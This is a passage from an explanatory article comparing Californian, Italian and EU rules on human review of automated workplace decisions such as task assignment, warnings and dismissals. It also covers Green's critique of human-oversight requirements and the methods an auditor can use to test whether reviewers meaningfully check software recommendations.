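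California's privacy rules come closer to covering staffing software. The state privacy agency's regulations on automated decisions took effect in January 2026, and businesses that already use automated systems for significant decisions have until 1 January 2027 to comply. The regulations apply only to businesses large enough to fall under the state's privacy act, but they count allocating or assigning work as a significant decision, along with hiring, pay, promotion and dismissal. Employers must notify workers beforehand and, if asked, explain how the system reached its decision. Workers can also opt out of some uses, though generally not of work assignment if the system works as intended and doesn't unlawfully discriminate.

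These duties apply only if the technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making, meaning that the business uses its output without human involvement. To count as involved, a person must know how to interpret the output, analyse it along with any other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. Staffing software is therefore not covered if a warehouse manager really does have the final say. It would be covered if a company enforced its recommendations, as Amazon's planning documents proposed, or if a manager nominally made the choice but had no time to analyse 200 rounds of recommendations a shift.

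SB 947 leaves these privacy regulations in place, so a Californian employer may have to comply with both. The privacy rules may not cover an employer whose manager analyses each recommendation and has the power to reject it, but that employer could still have to give notice under SB 947 if it relied primarily on the software.

### Void dismissals in Italy

Italy's penalty is much stronger than California's. Its Legislative Decree 179 of 7 October 2026, which is separate from its decree on liability, took effect on 23 October. Under Article 41, an employer that uses AI may not base final decisions on hiring, changing or ending employment solely on automated processing. The ban covers disciplinary measures and performance assessments. A human must make an effective and independent decision, and the employee can't waive this requirement, according to Legal 500's *AI At Workplace* (2026). Employees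 can also ask how much the AI contributed to the decision and what main factors it considered.

A decision that breaks the human-involvement rule is void. In Italian law, a void dismissal generally entitles the worker to reinstatement and back pay. For someone who earns €2,000 a month and waits 18 months for a judgment, back pay alone would come to €36,000, about 70 times the Californian penalty. The worker also has a strong reason to bring the case herself rather than depend on an official.

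However, the decree excludes recruitment and selection, even if software rejects a candidate before anyone reads the application. It also applies only to AI. A program that warns anyone who stays below 80 per cent of a quota for three shifts may not count as AI under the EU definition, because it follows a rule that a person wrote. If Amazon's system in 2018 worked roughly like that, an Italian employer could use a similar one without triggering Article 41. Article 22 of the GDPR would still apply, because it covers automated processing of any kind.

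For staffing software, the decree's safety provision may matter more. An employer's workplace risk assessment must cover AI that affects the organisation of work, production rates or safety decisions. The employer must therefore consider whether constant reassignment or a faster pace could injure people, though the provision doesn't put a person in charge of each reassignment.

### Platform workers and the EU AI Act

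The EU's Platform Work Directive (2024/2831) gives more detailed protection to a smaller group. It covers people, such as delivery riders, who find work through digital platforms that use automated systems to organise it, so it excludes most warehouse employees. A human being must make any decision to restrict, suspend or end a worker's account or contract. Workers can ask for a review and must get a reasoned written reply within two weeks. Platforms must evaluate the effects of their automated systems at least every two years and employ enough people to oversee those systems. These overseers must have competence, training and the authority to override automated decisions, and the platform may not punish them for using that authority.

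EU countries had until 2 December 2026 to put the directive into national law. If a country misses that deadline, workers generally can't enforce the directive directly against a private company.

The EU AI Act, by contrast, focuses on the system rather than on individual decisions. Software counts as high-risk if it is meant for decisions about promotion, dismissal or terms of work, for monitoring and evaluating performance, or for allocating tasks based on individual behaviour or personal traits. Under Article 14, the provider must design a high-risk system so that people can understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, disregard or reverse its output and stop it. Under Article 26, the employer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, and must tell workers and their representatives before using the system. Neither article requires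 a person to review every decision.

Under the condition about personal traits, a program that moves any available packer to the sorting area when it is short of people may not be high-risk. If a developer responded to the Amazon supervisor's complaint about differences between workers by adding data on each one's strength or speed, the improved program would probably be high-risk and could also discriminate by age or sex.

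These duties don't apply yet. The EU agreed in May 2026 to postpone the high-risk rules for areas including employment, as SCL's *European Parliament and Council of the EU agree Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reported. The rules were due to apply in August 2026 and will now apply from December 2027. Some other high-risk systems have until August 2028, according to Clubic's *EDRi : « On a l’impression que la Commission écoute davantage ceux qui enfreignent les règles »*.

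The laws cover quite different parts of a warehouse's decisions:

| Law | Moving a packer for an afternoon | Written warning | Dismissal |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Probably not covered | Covered if the effect is significant | Covered |
| SB 947 | No human review required | Covered | Covered |
| California privacy regulations | Covered if no human is involved | Not on the list of decisions | Covered if no human is involved |
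| Italian decree, Article 41 | Probably not covered, but part of the risk assessment | Covered if the employer uses AI | Covered if the employer uses AI |
| Platform Work Directive | Platform workers only | Platform workers only | Platform workers only |
| EU AI Act, from December 2027 | Covered if the system uses behaviour or traits | Covered if AI evaluates performance | Covered if AI is meant for such decisions |

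### Green's objection

Requiring a human may not improve any of these decisions. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2022) reviewed 41 such policies and argued that people often can't provide the oversight they demand, partly because of automation bias. The requirement can also legitimise flawed tools, since an agency can point to the human reviewer instead of showing that its software works. Green would require agencies to justify using an algorithm and provide evidence that the proposed oversight is effective, with public review before they adopt the algorithm.

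Green wrote about governments, but both objections apply to employers. Regulators' advice partly supports his objections. The European Union paper on human oversight warns that just including a human is unlikely to prevent wrongful outcomes, and that rules based on simplistic assumptions about oversight can leave duties unclear.

The first objection is strongest where people check a continuous flow of decisions. Suppose a large warehouse's software proposes 2,000 warnings a month. Spending ten minutes reviewing each one would take about 333 hours, or roughly two full-time jobs. Spending 30 seconds on each would take about 17 hours, and the employer could still record that a human had approved every warning.

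Dismissals are easier to review because there are fewer of them, they can usually wait a few days, and the reviewer can learn more by talking to the worker. The packer with the faulty scanner, for example, can explain that she was working. This is why it matters that Uber's drivers never got a hearing. A reviewer who hears from the worker doesn't need to concentrate harder than the software's designers assumed, because she has evidence that the software lacked.

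Even with a hearing, a reviewer might believe the log over the worker, especially if her own manager will ask why she rejected the recommendation. The conditions that regulators and courts have set are therefore best treated as necessary for a meaningful review, but not sufficient.

### What an auditor can check

Some of these conditions leave records, while others depend on what the reviewer was thinking.

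| Condition | What an auditor can check | What may stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | System permissions, and whether past reversals took effect | Informal pressure to agree |
| Time | Cases per reviewer and minutes spent on each | Whether the reviewer was paying attention |
| Information | A copy of the screen, the file and notes of the worker's explanation | How much weight the reviewer gave to each |
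| Competence | Results on test cases with known errors | Performance on other kinds of error |
| Independence | Reviewers' targets, and their pay and promotion after reversals | Fear of consequences that nobody wrote down |

A reviewer's authority to override the software is the easiest requirement to check on paper, but also the easiest to fake, as in the Polish employment offices where managers banned overrides. An auditor should therefore check whether reviewers have reversed any recommendations. Suppose a reviewer has upheld all of 300 recommended dismissals. If 5 per cent of the recommendations were wrong and she caught 80 per cent of those, she should have reversed about 12. The probability of no reversals would be 0.96³⁰⁰, or about 1 in 200,000. Either the software is wrong much less often than that or the reviewer isn't catching its errors.

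An auditor can check whether upheld dismissals were sound by having someone else re-examine a random sample of them, including an interview with each worker. If all 60 cases in a sample of 60 are sound, the error rate among upheld dismissals is probably below 5 per cent, by the rule of three. If several are wrong, the original review has failed, even if its paperwork is complete.

Employers can measure reviewers' competence more quickly with seeded faults. For dismissals, the employer could add an error to old files, such as a scanner fault or an approved absence that the system counted as idleness. The employer has to remove these files before any decision takes effect, so that nobody loses a job over a test. The test should also include a mock interview, since reviewing a file alone can't show whether the reviewer would have asked the right question.

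None of these checks directly measures whether the review improves decisions, which is how the European Union paper defines meaningful oversight. An employer could measure this by giving the same cases to the usual reviewer and to an experienced panel that doesn't see the software's recommendations. Suppose the software recommends 200 dismissals and the panel finds 30 of them unjustified. The reviewer reverses 12 of those 30, along with eight that the panel thought were justified. Her review is meaningful by that definition because it prevented 12 wrongful dismissals, but 18 of the 180 people still dismissed should have kept their jobs.

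That result would support Green's second objection even though the reviewer had enough time, authority and information. If faulty scanners caused 20 of the software's 30 errors, replacing them would prevent more wrongful dismissals than the reviewer did. An audit therefore has to measure the software's error rate as well as the reviewer's performance, and the employer needs to be willing to stop using the software if its error rate is too high. SB 947 requires an employer to discard an output that its reviewer finds inaccurate, but it doesn't require the employer to repair or withdraw the system that produced it.
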